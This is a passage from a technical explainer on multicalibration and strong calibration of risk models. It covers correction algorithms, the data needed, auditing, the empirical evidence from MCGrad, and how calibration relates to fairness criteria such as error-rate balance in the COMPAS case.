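Strong calibration with tolerance δ requires |p̂(x) − p0(x)| ≤ δ for every x. This sounds stricter than a requirement on subgroups, but the two are the same if a subgroup can be any set of people that the covariates define. Suppose a model overpredicts some people's risk by more than δ, and put all of them in one set:

O = {x : p̂(x) − p0(x) > δ}

Whether a person belongs to O depends only on x, so O is a subgroup. Every gap in O is above δ, so the mean gap is too. The same holds for the people whose risk the model underpredicts by more than δ. If no subgroup has a mean gap above δ in either direction, both sets must have zero probability. Conversely, if no individual's gap exceeds δ, no subgroup's mean gap can exceed it.

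In the example with four types of patient, the model gives a risk of 0.2 to types A and B and 0.6 to types C and D, while the true risks are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. With a tolerance of 0.05, O consists of types A and C. Its mean predicted risk is 0.4 and its event rate is 0.3.

Nobody can write down O without knowing the true risks, and there are too many candidates to try. Twenty yes/no covariates give 1,048,576 combinations of values, and a subgroup can include or exclude each one, so the number of possible subgroups has more than 315,000 digits. But only 87,441 subgroups can be defined by fixing the values of at most four covariates, as in "smokers over 60 with diabetes".

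Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) introduced multicalibration for this reason in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They point out that protecting every subgroup would essentially require perfect predictions, which a small sample can't provide. They imagine an auditor who looks at the outcomes afterwards and finds a group that did better than the model predicted. The learner may have overlooked the group, or its members may have been lucky. Their solution is to hold the learner responsible for all the groups, and only the groups, that someone could have picked out efficiently from the covariates, for example with a rule about four covariates or a small decision tree.

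### The definition

Let C be the chosen collection of groups. A slice is the part of a group S that receives the same predicted risk v or, in practice, a risk in the same narrow range. A model is α-multicalibrated on C if, for every group S in C and every level v,

|E[p0(x) − p̂(x) | x in S, p̂(x) = v]| ≤ α

The definition exempts up to a fraction α of each group, because some slices contain too few people to estimate their event rate. The choice of C determines how strict the requirement is, from an approximate form of moderate calibration when C contains only the whole population to strong calibration with tolerance α when C contains every possible subgroup.

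In the four-type example, the model passes if the collection C contains only the whole population and the group of types A and B, because the event rate in that group is 0.2, as predicted. Adding the group of types A and C exposes the error. In this group, the members with a predicted risk of 0.2 are all type A, whose event rate is 0.1, and those with a predicted risk of 0.6 are all type C, whose event rate is 0.5.

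Checking slices reveals errors that cancel out in a group's average. Under multiaccuracy, a weaker requirement, only each group's average predicted risk must be close to its event rate. The model meets this requirement exactly for the group of A and D, where both values are 0.4. Yet it overpredicts by 0.1 in the slice at 0.2 (type A) and underpredicts by 0.1 in the slice at 0.6 (type D).

### Correcting a model step by step

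Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated model. It can start from an existing model or from a prediction of 0.5 for everybody. It then checks each slice that is large enough, and if the event rate and mean prediction differ by at least α, it shifts every prediction in that slice by the difference. It repeats this until no such slice remains, then replaces each prediction with the average of all predictions in the same narrow range.

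Suppose C contains the whole population and the group of A and C, and the algorithm starts from the model in the example. It makes four corrections:

| Slice | Who is in it | Old prediction | Event rate and new prediction | Mean squared gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of A and C, at 0.2 | A | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0075 |
| Group of A and C, at 0.6 | C | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0050 |
| Whole population, at 0.2 | B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.0025 |
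| Whole population, at 0.6 | D | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0 |

The algorithm can correct B and D even though no group in C separates them from the others. Once type A's prediction has moved to 0.1, only type B has a prediction of 0.2, and the slice's event rate of 0.3 shows that this prediction is too low.

The result depends on the starting model. If the algorithm begins with 0.5 for everybody and uses the same two groups, it first lowers all predictions to 0.4, then moves A and C to 0.3 and B and D to 0.5. The predictions now match the event rate in every slice, so the algorithm stops, but the prediction for every patient is off by 0.2. This model is multicalibrated on these groups, yet it is further from the true risks than the original model, which was not multicalibrated. Calling a model multicalibrated therefore means little without the list of groups, and even with the list it doesn't imply that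 the predictions are close to individual risks.

### Why the corrections stop

The correction process eventually ends, even though the groups overlap and fixing one slice can create a gap in another. The proof resembles the one for reconciling two models, but it tracks the average squared difference between true and predicted risk, E[(p0 − p̂)²], instead of the Brier score. Nobody can observe this quantity, but the proof depends only on how much each correction lowers it.

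Take a slice that contains a share β of the population and has a mean gap Δ = E[p0 − p̂ | slice]. After the algorithm adds Δ to each prediction in the slice, the slice's average squared gap is

E[(p0 − p̂ − Δ)²] = E[(p0 − p̂)²] − 2Δ² + Δ² = E[(p0 − p̂)²] − Δ²

The average squared gap over the whole population therefore falls by βΔ², which is at least βα² because the algorithm corrects only gaps of at least α. If a shift takes a prediction below 0 or above 1, the algorithm moves it back to 0 or 1, which brings it closer to the true risk.

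If the algorithm starts by predicting 0.5 for everyone, each prediction is within 0.5 of the true risk, so the average squared gap is at most 0.25. With α = 0.05 and slices that each contain at least 1% of the population, every correction lowers this average by at least 0.05² × 0.01 = 0.000025. Since the average cannot fall below zero, the algorithm makes at most 0.25 / 0.000025 = 10,000 corrections. A correction may reopen a gap in an overlapping group, but it still lowers the average across the whole population.

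The bound does not depend on how many groups C contains or how complicated the true risks are. The finished model is the starting model plus at most 10,000 corrections, each applying to one group at one level of prediction. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use this to show that a multicalibrated model only needs to be moderately more complex than the rules that define the groups.

Multicalibration also need not reduce accuracy, because each correction in the proof lowers the Brier score by the same amount as the average squared gap. The formal theorem is weaker, guaranteeing only a multicalibrated model whose average squared gap exceeds that of the best model in some comparison set by less than 6α. With α = 0.05, that allowance is 0.3, which is more than 0.25, the largest possible squared gap for a model that gives everybody 0.5. For practical values of α, the argument about corrections is therefore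 the better reason to expect no loss of accuracy.

### From a population to a sample

So far the algorithm has used the exact event rate in every slice, but a hospital has to estimate these rates from a sample. Estimation error alone does little harm. If the estimate of the gap is off by η, the correction lowers the average squared gap by β(Δ² − η²), so it still helps as long as the error is smaller than the gap.

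Reusing the same records is a more serious problem. The slices at each step depend on earlier corrections, which themselves depended on the sample, so the algorithm can fit noise by correcting slices where the sample happens to be unusual. Multiaccuracy mostly avoids this because its groups are known in advance. The number of records it requires grows roughly like log|C| / (α²γ), where |C| is the number of groups and γ is the smallest group's share of the population.

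Drawing fresh records for every correction would solve the problem but require an enormous number of records. Estimating an event rate near 0.5 to within 0.025, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,500 records in the slice. If the slice contains 1% of the population, each correction needs a sample of about 150,000. Ten thousand corrections would then use 1.5 billion records.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead restrict what the algorithm can learn from the sample. The algorithm submits its average prediction for a slice and receives either confirmation that it is close enough to the event rate or, if it isn't, a slightly noisy estimate of that rate. This borrows from differential privacy, a set of methods for answering questions about data while revealing very little about any single record, which also gives the algorithm little chance to overfit to individual records. The number of records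 required grows like log|C| / (α^5.5 γ^1.5), compared with log|C| / (α⁶γ⁶) for the simplest approach with fresh samples.

The amount of data needed depends only on the logarithm of the number of groups, so squaring the number of groups only doubles it. Computing time is a greater obstacle. The basic algorithm checks every group in turn, and under standard cryptographic assumptions, no algorithm can avoid a worst-case running time that grows as some power of the number of groups. Instead of checking every group, practical methods train a model, such as a set of decision trees, to find where the errors are.

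### Real and simulated outcomes

Dawid doubted that an individual has an objective risk at all. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask instead whether anyone could show that a model's probabilities are wrong. They compare real patients' outcomes with outcomes that a computer simulates from the predictions, so that a patient with a predicted risk of 0.2 has the event in 20% of simulations. A test A looks at a patient's covariates, an outcome and perhaps the prediction, and returns 1 or 0. The model is outcome indistinguishable for a class of tests if every test in the class satisfies

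|P(A = 1 with real outcomes) − P(A = 1 with simulated outcomes)| ≤ ε

Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing a program that predicts five-year survival, and define four levels of access. At the first, the board sees only patient files and outcomes, and the outcomes may be real or simulated. At the second, it also sees the prediction for each of those patients. At the third, it can request predictions for any patient it can think of, and at the fourth, it can read the program's code.

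Multicalibration corresponds to the level at which the board sees the predictions for the sampled patients, and multiaccuracy to the level at which it doesn't. For a test that sees x and p̂(x), the difference between the two probabilities is

E[(A(x, 1, p̂(x)) − A(x, 0, p̂(x))) · (p0(x) − p̂(x))]

Each test thus weights the model's errors. For example, one test returns 1 if the patient is of type A or C, has a predicted risk of 0.2 and had the event. In the four-type example, it returns 1 for 2.5% of patients with real outcomes and 5% with simulated ones. The difference is the slice's share of the population, 0.25, times its gap, 0.1. A test that uses only the prediction and the outcome detects no difference, because 10% of patients have both a prediction of 0.2 and an event, whether outcomes are real or simulated. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025)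 describes ordinary calibration as passing every such test. In multicalibration, the tests can also use group membership.

This gives an individual prediction a usable meaning without settling what the person's true risk is. As in the earlier rain example, half of the patients might have a true risk of 1 and the rest 0. If no efficient test can tell which patients are which, a model that gives everybody 0.5 passes every efficient test, and nobody with limited computing power can build a better one.

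The two higher levels require much more computation. Models that pass such tests exist, but the ones Dwork and colleagues construct can grow exponentially in size in 1/ε². They also prove, under plausible assumptions about computational complexity, that no construction can keep the size polynomial in 1/ε and the complexity of the tests. They conclude that auditors should be able to query a risk model on any case, because this access lets them apply a stricter standard than they could by seeing only its past predictions.

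### How much data multicalibration requires

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles how the number of records must grow as the permitted error shrinks. It measures error by adding up the gaps over all levels of prediction within a group, each weighted by its slice's share of the population, and taking the worst group:

error = max over S in C of Σ_v P(x in S, p̂(x) = v) · |mean gap in the slice|

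A learner needs about ε⁻³ records to bring multicalibration error below ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Plain calibration needs only about ε⁻², because a model can predict the overall event rate for everybody. Halving the permitted error therefore requires eight times as many records for multicalibration, compared with four times as many for plain calibration.

The result holds when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks, up to any fixed power of 1/ε. With a fixed number of groups, the rate stays at ε⁻². This is because k groups divide the population into at most 2^k cells by membership, and a learner can estimate the event rate in each cell. Doing so introduces a factor of up to 2^k, which is small for three groups but exceeds a million for twenty.

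The lower bound uses a population with about m = 1/ε kinds of patient, whose true risks rise in small steps. The proof constructs groups that prevent the learner from lumping different kinds of patient together, and the number of groups grows only as a power of log(1/ε). Any model multicalibrated on these groups must be close to the true risks on average. The learner therefore has to distinguish risks that differ by about 1/m, which takes about m² records for each of the m kinds, or m³ in total. So multicalibration needs the extra records where it comes close to strong calibration.

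The matching upper bound comes from a learner that rounds its predictions to m levels. Rounding adds an error of about 1/m, and estimating m event rates from n records adds about √(m/n). Setting both errors to ε gives n = ε⁻³. Earlier methods needed many more records, and the original algorithm's guarantee translates to about ε⁻⁷.

The first methods to reach ε⁻³ produced randomized models, which may give two identical patients different risks. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) shows that a model with fixed predictions can do as well. Fixing the random draws in advance can fail. Suppose patients fall into two equal groups, one that never has the event and one that always does. A randomized model gives the first group a risk of 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and does the reverse for the second group. It is perfectly calibrated,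 because one third of the patients who receive 1/3 have the event, as do two thirds of those who receive 2/3. But if each group gets a single fixed prediction of 1/3 or 2/3, the calibration error is at least 1/6. Noarov and Roth solve this by first estimating an interval for the event rate of each covariate combination that occurs repeatedly. The more often a combination occurs, the narrower its interval, and the less the random draws for those patients can vary.

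Researchers have also looked for cheaper requirements. Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, study models that are calibrated overall and also have the right average in each group. The following rates ignore logarithmic factors and, except in the first two rows, allow the number of groups to grow as a power of 1/ε:

| Requirement | Records grow like | Increase needed to halve the error |
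|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | ε⁻² | 4 times |
| Multicalibration, fixed number of groups | ε⁻² | 4 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, randomized model | ε^(−5/2) | 5.7 times |
| Calibrated multiaccuracy, fixed predictions | ε^(−8/3) | 6.3 times |
| Multicalibration | ε⁻³ | 8 times |

Calibrated multiaccuracy is enough for several theoretical uses of multicalibration, but an auditor who relies on it can miss errors within a subgroup. In the four-type example, the model is calibrated overall and has the right average for the group of A and D, so it passes the test for that group even though its predictions are wrong for both types.

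Predicting more than one quantity requires still more data. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, consider a hospital that wants to predict the mean, variance and skewness (how lopsided the variation is) of each patient's length of stay. Calibrating all three together takes about ε⁻⁵ records.

These rates show how the data requirement scales, but they aren't sample sizes. The error is also weighted by each group's share of the population, so with ε = 0.05, predictions for a group that makes up 5% of the population can be completely wrong without exceeding the limit. To guarantee an average gap of at most 0.05 in a group that makes up 1% of the population, ε would have to be 0.0005. The definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues avoids this by measuring each gap relative to its own slice, which is why their data requirement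 depends explicitly on the size of the smallest group.

### Auditing the distance to multicalibration

An auditor may want to know how much a model's predictions would have to change to make it multicalibrated. Derhake, Devic and colleagues (2026) define this distance in *Auditability and the Landscape of Distance to Multicalibration* as the smallest average change that produces a perfectly multicalibrated model. They prove that, in general, no finite sample is enough to determine it, even approximately.

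Their example has three equally common types of patient, with true risks of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8 + a. One group contains the first two types and the other contains the last two. The model predicts a risk of 0.5 for everyone. If a = 0, the event rate is 0.5 in both groups, so the model is perfectly multicalibrated and the distance is zero.

If a is even slightly above zero, the second group's event rate is 0.5 + a/2. A model could be calibrated in the first group by predicting 0.5 for both of its types, and in the second by predicting 0.5 + a/2 for both. But the middle type belongs to both groups and can have only one prediction. Only a model that predicts the three true risks is exactly calibrated in both groups, so the distance jumps to just over 0.3. Since a can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of records is enough to tell the two situations apart.

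Approximate multicalibration can still be checked. When a is tiny, the largest gap in either group is also tiny, and an auditor can confirm this from a sample. But the example shows that small gaps in every group don't imply that a perfectly multicalibrated model is nearby. An auditor should therefore report the estimated gap for each group without presenting it as the amount of correction the model needs.

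Derhake and colleagues propose a version of the distance that also requires calibration on every intersection of groups. The middle type in the example is such an intersection, so the distance is 0.3 even when a = 0 and no longer jumps. An auditor can estimate this version from a moderate sample when there are only a few groups and all their intersections are reasonably common. But k groups can have about 2^k distinct intersections. In the worst case, the number of records needed to tell a distance of 0 from one of 0.5 grows exponentially with k, because the auditor almost never sees two patients from the same intersection.

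### Evidence on correcting models after training

The theory shows that a correction step can work, but not that it is the best use of limited data. Records that a hospital reserves for the correction cannot help train the original model. Hansen and colleagues examined this trade-off in 2024. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) reports that they found ordinary calibration methods gave smaller subgroup errors than a separate multicalibration step on some benchmark tasks. One such method is isotonic regression, which adjusts the predicted risks to match event rates while keeping patients in the same order.

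In theory, ordinary training might be enough to achieve multicalibration. A sufficiently flexible model that minimizes its prediction error leaves no pattern in its residuals that a simpler model could find, so it is multicalibrated on groups that the simpler model can describe. However, the theorem assumes perfect training, and we cannot tell from it how simple those groups must be for a given network.

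The strongest newer evidence for a separate step comes from *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta. Their method doesn't need a list of groups. It trains a series of decision trees to correct the existing model, and gives the trees the current prediction as an additional covariate. In the four-type example, a tree could then split off type A patients with a prediction of 0.2, which is a slice. Each round starts from the previous round's corrected predictions. The method stops when the error on held-out data no longer falls, so it may make no correction at all.

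Tax and colleagues compared methods for correcting a logistic regression on 11 public data sets. They scored each method by the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, first for a very large set of automatically generated groups and then for a short list of groups chosen in advance:

| Method | Average reduction, generated groups | Average reduction, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
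| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| A boosting method without rounding | 11.9% | 51% |
| Original multicalibration algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

These results qualify the 2024 finding. The original algorithm did better than isotonic regression on the listed groups, which it was given, but worse on the much larger set of generated groups, where it increased the error on four data sets. It also made the model worse at ranking people, by 5% on average. MCGrad was best on 10 of the 11 data sets for the generated groups but on only 5 for the listed ones.

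The size of the data set mattered a great deal. MCGrad removed 93% of the error on a data set with 3.2 million records, but 4% on one with 30,000 and 2.8% on the smallest, which covered medical visits by 11,079 people and had little miscalibration to begin with. Some of the average gain may come from the weakness of the starting model, a logistic regression, since decision trees can find interactions that it misses. The comparison did not include decision trees trained on all the data from the start.

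Meta's live systems provide a harder test, because many of their models were already built from decision trees. On one platform, Tax and colleagues added MCGrad to 27 such models and compared them with the versions in use, which relied on Platt scaling (refitting the intercept and slope of the log odds). MCGrad did significantly better in 24 of the 27 live comparisons. On a second platform, it reduced prediction error in 88.7% of 120 models, and in 80.3% of 65 models in a later period. The median improvement was small, at 1.39% and 0.86%, although the usual measure of overall calibration error fell by more than half. In the later period, calibration error rose by at least 26% in a tenth of the models. Tax and colleagues examined some of the models that got worse and mostly blamed mistakes in setting up the data, such as training and testing on different populations.

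The production figures measure overall accuracy and calibration, so they show that the method is useful at scale but not how much it reduced errors in particular subgroups. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon have since given a guarantee for this type of method that covers the worst group, not just the average one. It holds if the trees are flexible enough to correct any group within any range of predictions, and if the final predictions are rounded to a limited number of levels. The method still doesn't require less data than standard methods, because more flexible trees need more records to train.

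A multicalibration step now looks worthwhile for a company with millions of records, but a hospital with a few thousand has much less reason to expect a benefit. The hospital may do better to train one good model on all its records, then use later patients to check the model in the subgroups it cares about.

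## What strong calibration implies for fairness and what it leaves out

Hospitals often check a model in subgroups for fairness as well as accuracy. Feng and colleagues write that models calibrated for every subgroup "satisfy strong notions of algorithmic fairness". Such models do satisfy fairness criteria that compare people with the same predicted risk, but they generally don't satisfy criteria that compare how often decisions are wrong in each group or how many people they select from it.

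### The main criteria

Most of these criteria compare two groups, such as women and men, and several concern decisions based on a risk threshold. In the table, the model "flags" everyone whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does strong calibration imply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | People with the same predicted risk have the same event rate in both groups | Yes, for every group the covariates can define |
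| Calibration within groups | That event rate also equals the predicted risk | Yes, for the same groups |
| Predictive parity | Flagged people have the same event rate in both groups | Only in special cases |
| Equal error rates | Among people without the event, the model flags the same share of both groups, and likewise among people with it | No |
| Statistical parity | The model flags the same share of both groups | No |
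| Individual fairness | Similar people get similar predictions | Only if similar people have similar true risks |

Names for these fairness criteria also vary. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, call sufficiency "between-group calibration", and others call equal error rates "error rate balance" or "separation".

### People with the same predicted risk

Strong calibration implies calibration within groups, because the members of a group who share a predicted risk form a subgroup that the covariates can define. It also implies sufficiency. Multicalibration guarantees approximate calibration within each group on a chosen list.

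Allowing a tolerance δ weakens the guarantee. If δ is 0.05, patients with a predicted risk of 20% could have an event rate of 15% in one ethnic group and 25% in another, and the model would still be within the tolerance. In general, the event rates of two groups with the same prediction can differ by up to 2δ.

Calibration in the whole population does not imply calibration within groups, as the example with four types of patient showed. Sufficiency is also a weak condition on its own. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) point out that a score equal to one minus the true risk satisfies sufficiency, even though the score ranks everyone in reverse order of risk.

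They also show how a lender could discriminate with scores that are calibrated within groups. Suppose a bank wants to refuse Black applicants without using race. Black and white applicants from the same zip code default equally often, but most Black applicants live in zip codes with high default rates, so the bank predicts risk from the zip code alone. In one zip code, income and credit history might show that half of the applicants have a default risk of 5% and the other half 35%. The bank gives all of them a score of 20% and refuses them all, including those with a 5% risk. This resembles redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans to whole neighbourhoods.

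A model strongly calibrated on income and credit history would have to predict risks of 5% and 35% for these applicants. This best supports the claim by Feng and colleagues, because strong calibration rules out a form of discrimination that calibration within racial groups allows. However, an auditor can detect the problem only if the covariates include income and credit history.

### Correct risks with unequal error rates

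Suppose half of the people in group 1 have a true risk of 0.2 and half have 0.6. In group 2, 80% have a true risk of 0.2 and 20% have 0.6. The model predicts every risk exactly, and a court or clinic flags everyone whose predicted risk is 0.5 or higher.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Event rate in the whole group | 40% | 28% |
| Share flagged | 50% | 20% |
| Event rate among flagged people | 60% | 60% |
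| Share flagged among people without the event (false positive rate) | 33% | 11% |
| Share flagged among people with the event (true positive rate) | 75% | 43% |

Out of 100 people in group 1, the model flags 50, of whom 30 have the event and 20 do not. Of the 50 it does not flag, 10 have the event and 40 do not. The false positive rate is therefore 20 out of 60, and the true positive rate is 30 out of 40. In group 2, the false positive rate is 8 out of 72, and the true positive rate is 12 out of 28.

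The model satisfies predictive parity at this threshold, but only because everybody it flags has the same risk. If the threshold were 0.1, the model would flag everyone, and the event rates among flagged people would be 40% in one group and 28% in the other. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains that a calibrated score can fail predictive parity because the groups' scores may be distributed differently above the threshold. Calibration guarantees predictive parity when the score has only two possible values. Feng and colleagues can describe strong calibration as a generalization of predictive parity only in this limited sense.

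### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it was biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that high-risk defendants of both races reoffended at similar rates.

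Both findings were correct, and a short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's event rate, PPV the event rate among its flagged members, and FPR and TPR its false and true positive rates. Out of n people, the tool correctly flags p · TPR · n. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)n people without the event gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

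If two groups have the same PPV but different event rates, they cannot also have the same FPR and TPR, unless the tool flags nobody with the event or is never wrong about those it flags. Chouldechova analysed data from Broward County, Florida, in which 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were recorded as reoffending, so equal PPVs made unequal error rates unavoidable.

These differences matter if a high-risk label leads to a harsher penalty. If the label adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group 1 of the two-group example who would not have reoffended serve an average of 2.7 months more than such people in group 2. Chouldechova also found that criminal history did not fully explain the gap in Broward County. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.72 times as high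 after adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge.

Equalizing the false positive rates while keeping predictive parity would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend. Chouldechova suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, and finds that a difference of only 0.05 in PPV between groups allows a wide range of error rates. A strongly calibrated model's predictions can't be adjusted to provide this flexibility, because they must match each individual's true risk. A court could still set a different threshold for each group.

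*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result that needs no threshold. It replaces equal error rates with two "balance" conditions. The average predicted risk must be the same in both groups among people who have the event, and likewise among people who do not. In the two-group example, these averages are 0.50 and 0.37 for people with the event, and 0.33 and 0.24 for people without it, so the model fails both conditions.

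The theorem states that calibration within groups is compatible with both balance conditions only if the groups have equal event rates or every true risk is 0 or 1. The proof takes a few lines. Let b be a group's event rate, v the average predicted risk of its members who have the event, and u the average for those who do not. Calibration makes the group's overall average prediction equal to b, so

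(1 − b)u + bv = b, which rearranges to u = b/(1 − b) · (1 − v)

Balance requires u and v to be the same in both groups. For groups 1 and 2, b/(1 − b) is about 0.67 and 0.39, so 0.67(1 − v) must equal 0.39(1 − v). The two are equal only if v = 1, which makes u = 0. The model would then give a risk of 1 to everyone who has the event and 0 to everyone else.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the true risk is known for every combination of covariates, so more data or a better model would not remove the conflict. Their "perfect prediction" exception requires knowing each person's outcome in advance, which is much more than knowing their true risk. Slightly weakening the three conditions does not help much either, because a model can come close to satisfying all of them only if the situation is close to one of the two exceptions.

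A strongly calibrated model may have different true positive rates across groups even when their event rates are equal. If everyone in a group 3 has a true risk of 0.4 given the recorded covariates, the group's event rate is 40%, the same as group 1's. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags half of group 1 and nobody in group 3, so the true positive rate is 75% in group 1 and 0% in group 3. A model that gave 0.4 to everybody in both groups would satisfy calibration within groups and both balance conditions, but it would violate strong calibration by discarding correct information about group 1.

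A group like this can arise when the available records contain little information about its members. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports that groups for which prediction is harder tend to receive less extreme risk estimates. A programme with limited places that selects the people with the highest estimated risk is therefore likely to choose too few from these groups. The remedy is to collect more informative covariates, but strong calibration on the existing ones does not show whether any are missing.

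### Similar people

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) introduced a criterion that applies to individuals. It assumes a measure d(x, x′) of how different two people are for the purpose at hand, and requires that the treatment of any two people differ by no more than this distance. For predicted risks, the requirement is

|p̂(x) − p̂(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

A strongly calibrated model satisfies a different inequality:

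|p̂(x) − p̂(x′)| ≤ |p0(x) − p0(x′)| + 2δ

Strong calibration therefore implies individual fairness, to within 2δ, if similar people have similar true risks. Suppose two sisters match on everything except a genetic variant, and their true risks of a disease are 0.1 and 0.6. An exactly calibrated model must predict 0.1 for one and 0.6 for the other. Whether this is unfair depends on whether the sisters are similar under d. Individual fairness doesn't imply strong calibration, because a model that gives everybody the same prediction treats similar people alike even if their true risks differ.

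Individual fairness requires a measure of similarity, which is hard to choose in practice. This is one reason why Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, preferred calibration and group comparisons for an audit of skin cancer models. *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) proposes that insurers measure similarity by customers' expected losses. A strongly calibrated model would then satisfy individual fairness. But this measure assumes an answer to the moral question of which differences should affect the price. If postcode predicts claims, customers who differ only in postcode count as different, even if someone thinks postcode should be irrelevant to the price.

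Individual fairness can also fail when a decision depends on a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, people with predicted risks of 0.49 and 0.51 receive opposite decisions even though their predictions are almost identical. *Fairness Through Awareness* uses randomized decisions so that two such people would have nearly the same chance of each decision.

### Errors that strong calibration cannot detect

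Feng and colleagues say at the end of their paper that strong calibration measures only statistical bias, which is a failure of the model to match the data. Societal bias is a failure of the data to match the desired state of the world, and a strongly calibrated model can reproduce that bias exactly.

Biased records do not clearly belong in either category, because they are inaccurate about the world as it is. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but they usually observe only who is arrested or convicted. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose that 40% of released defendants in each of two neighbourhoods commit another crime, and that the police arrest half of them in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The records show rates of 20% and 10%. A model that predicts these rates is strongly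 calibrated for arrest but makes the first neighbourhood look twice as dangerous as the second. Tests that use only the arrest records cannot detect this error.

Corbett-Davies and Goel call this "label bias" and consider it perhaps the most serious obstacle to fair prediction. One partial solution is to predict an outcome that is recorded more accurately. They cite evidence that arrests for violent crime are less racially biased than arrests for drug offences. Lenders have an easier task because a missed payment is the event they want to predict.

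Errors in the covariates are easier to handle. If the police arrest Black drug sellers more often than white ones, a past drug arrest is weaker evidence of a Black defendant's behaviour than of a white defendant's. A model that includes race among its covariates can learn to give Black defendants' arrests less weight, if the outcomes are accurate. If race is missing, the true risk p0(x) is an average over defendants whose identical records reflect different behaviour.

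The same problem arises whenever a relevant attribute is absent from the covariates. A longer version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023) uses diabetes as an example. Asian Americans have a higher rate of diabetes than white Americans of the same age and body mass index, so a model that uses only those two covariates can be strongly calibrated on them and still underestimate the risk of Asian patients. Corbett-Davies and colleagues calculate that if doctors screen everyone with a predicted risk of at least 1.5%, the effective thresholds are about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients.

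COMPAS is roughly calibrated by race but not by gender. Women with a score of 7 reoffend about 55% of the time, compared with about 65% for men with the same score. A woman with a score of 7 is about as likely to reoffend as a man with a score of 5.

An auditor can look for such errors by adding the attribute to the covariates used in the audit, even if the model does not use it. Correcting the model by adding the attribute is more controversial. Some laws forbid race-specific or gender-specific risk estimates, although Wisconsin courts use separate tools for men and women, with the approval of the state's supreme court. Corbett-Davies and colleagues also worry that race-specific medical scores could encourage false beliefs about inherent differences between races. They note that leaving out an attribute sometimes makes decisions only slightly worse, and these concerns may then outweigh the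 loss.

Even with accurate records and every relevant covariate, the risks may reflect past injustice. In Broward County, the police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that discrimination helped produce such differences, but argue that it is misleading to call a model unfair for describing them accurately. That is a reasonable defence of the prediction, but it does not justify every use a court might make of it, since a policy of detaining everyone above some risk would detain people because of disadvantages they did not choose.

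### The case for accurate individual risks

Corbett-Davies and Goel, the strongest defenders of accurate risks, want the best available estimate of each person's risk and the same threshold for everyone. This is much closer to strong calibration than to calibration within groups, which they consider too weak, as their redlining example shows.

The fairness argument, like net benefit, starts from a risk threshold that reflects the harms and benefits of a decision. When true risks are known, using the same threshold for everyone gives each patient the better option, so no one has to accept a worse one for the sake of the group.

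Corbett-Davies and colleagues apply this argument to a national health survey of about 15,000 adults. At a threshold of 1.5%, doctors would screen 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. The false positive rates would be 79% and 67%. Doctors could screen 75% of each group by using thresholds of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for white patients. But some Asian patients would then miss a test they needed, and some white patients would have a test that wasn't worthwhile.

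Error rates are a poor guide to fairness here because they depend on people far from the threshold, whose treatment is not in doubt. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that for almost every set of group risk distributions, a policy that makes the best decision for each person violates both statistical parity and equal false positive rates. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) also favours judging decisions by each person's outcome probability, rather than adjusting the decisions afterwards to equalize groups.

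A lower false positive rate can even be a sign of worse treatment. In the two-group example, suppose the police start arresting people from group 1 for minor offences, which adds 60 people with no risk of the event. The court releases them all, and the group's false positive rate falls from 33% to 17%. Corbett-Davies and Goel also made the predictions for Black defendants in Broward County less accurate by repeatedly merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them their average risk. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal only when the score for ranking Black defendants by risk had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. By then, many of the Black defendants above the threshold were there by chance and were not among the riskiest.

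### The case against, and the replies

One objection is that people who would never have reoffended are burdened more in one group than in the other. Kleinberg and colleagues note that such people "have done nothing to warrant these higher scores". But a court cannot identify them in advance. To equalize the error rates, it would have to treat people with the same risk differently because of their group, and some of those people would also have done nothing wrong.

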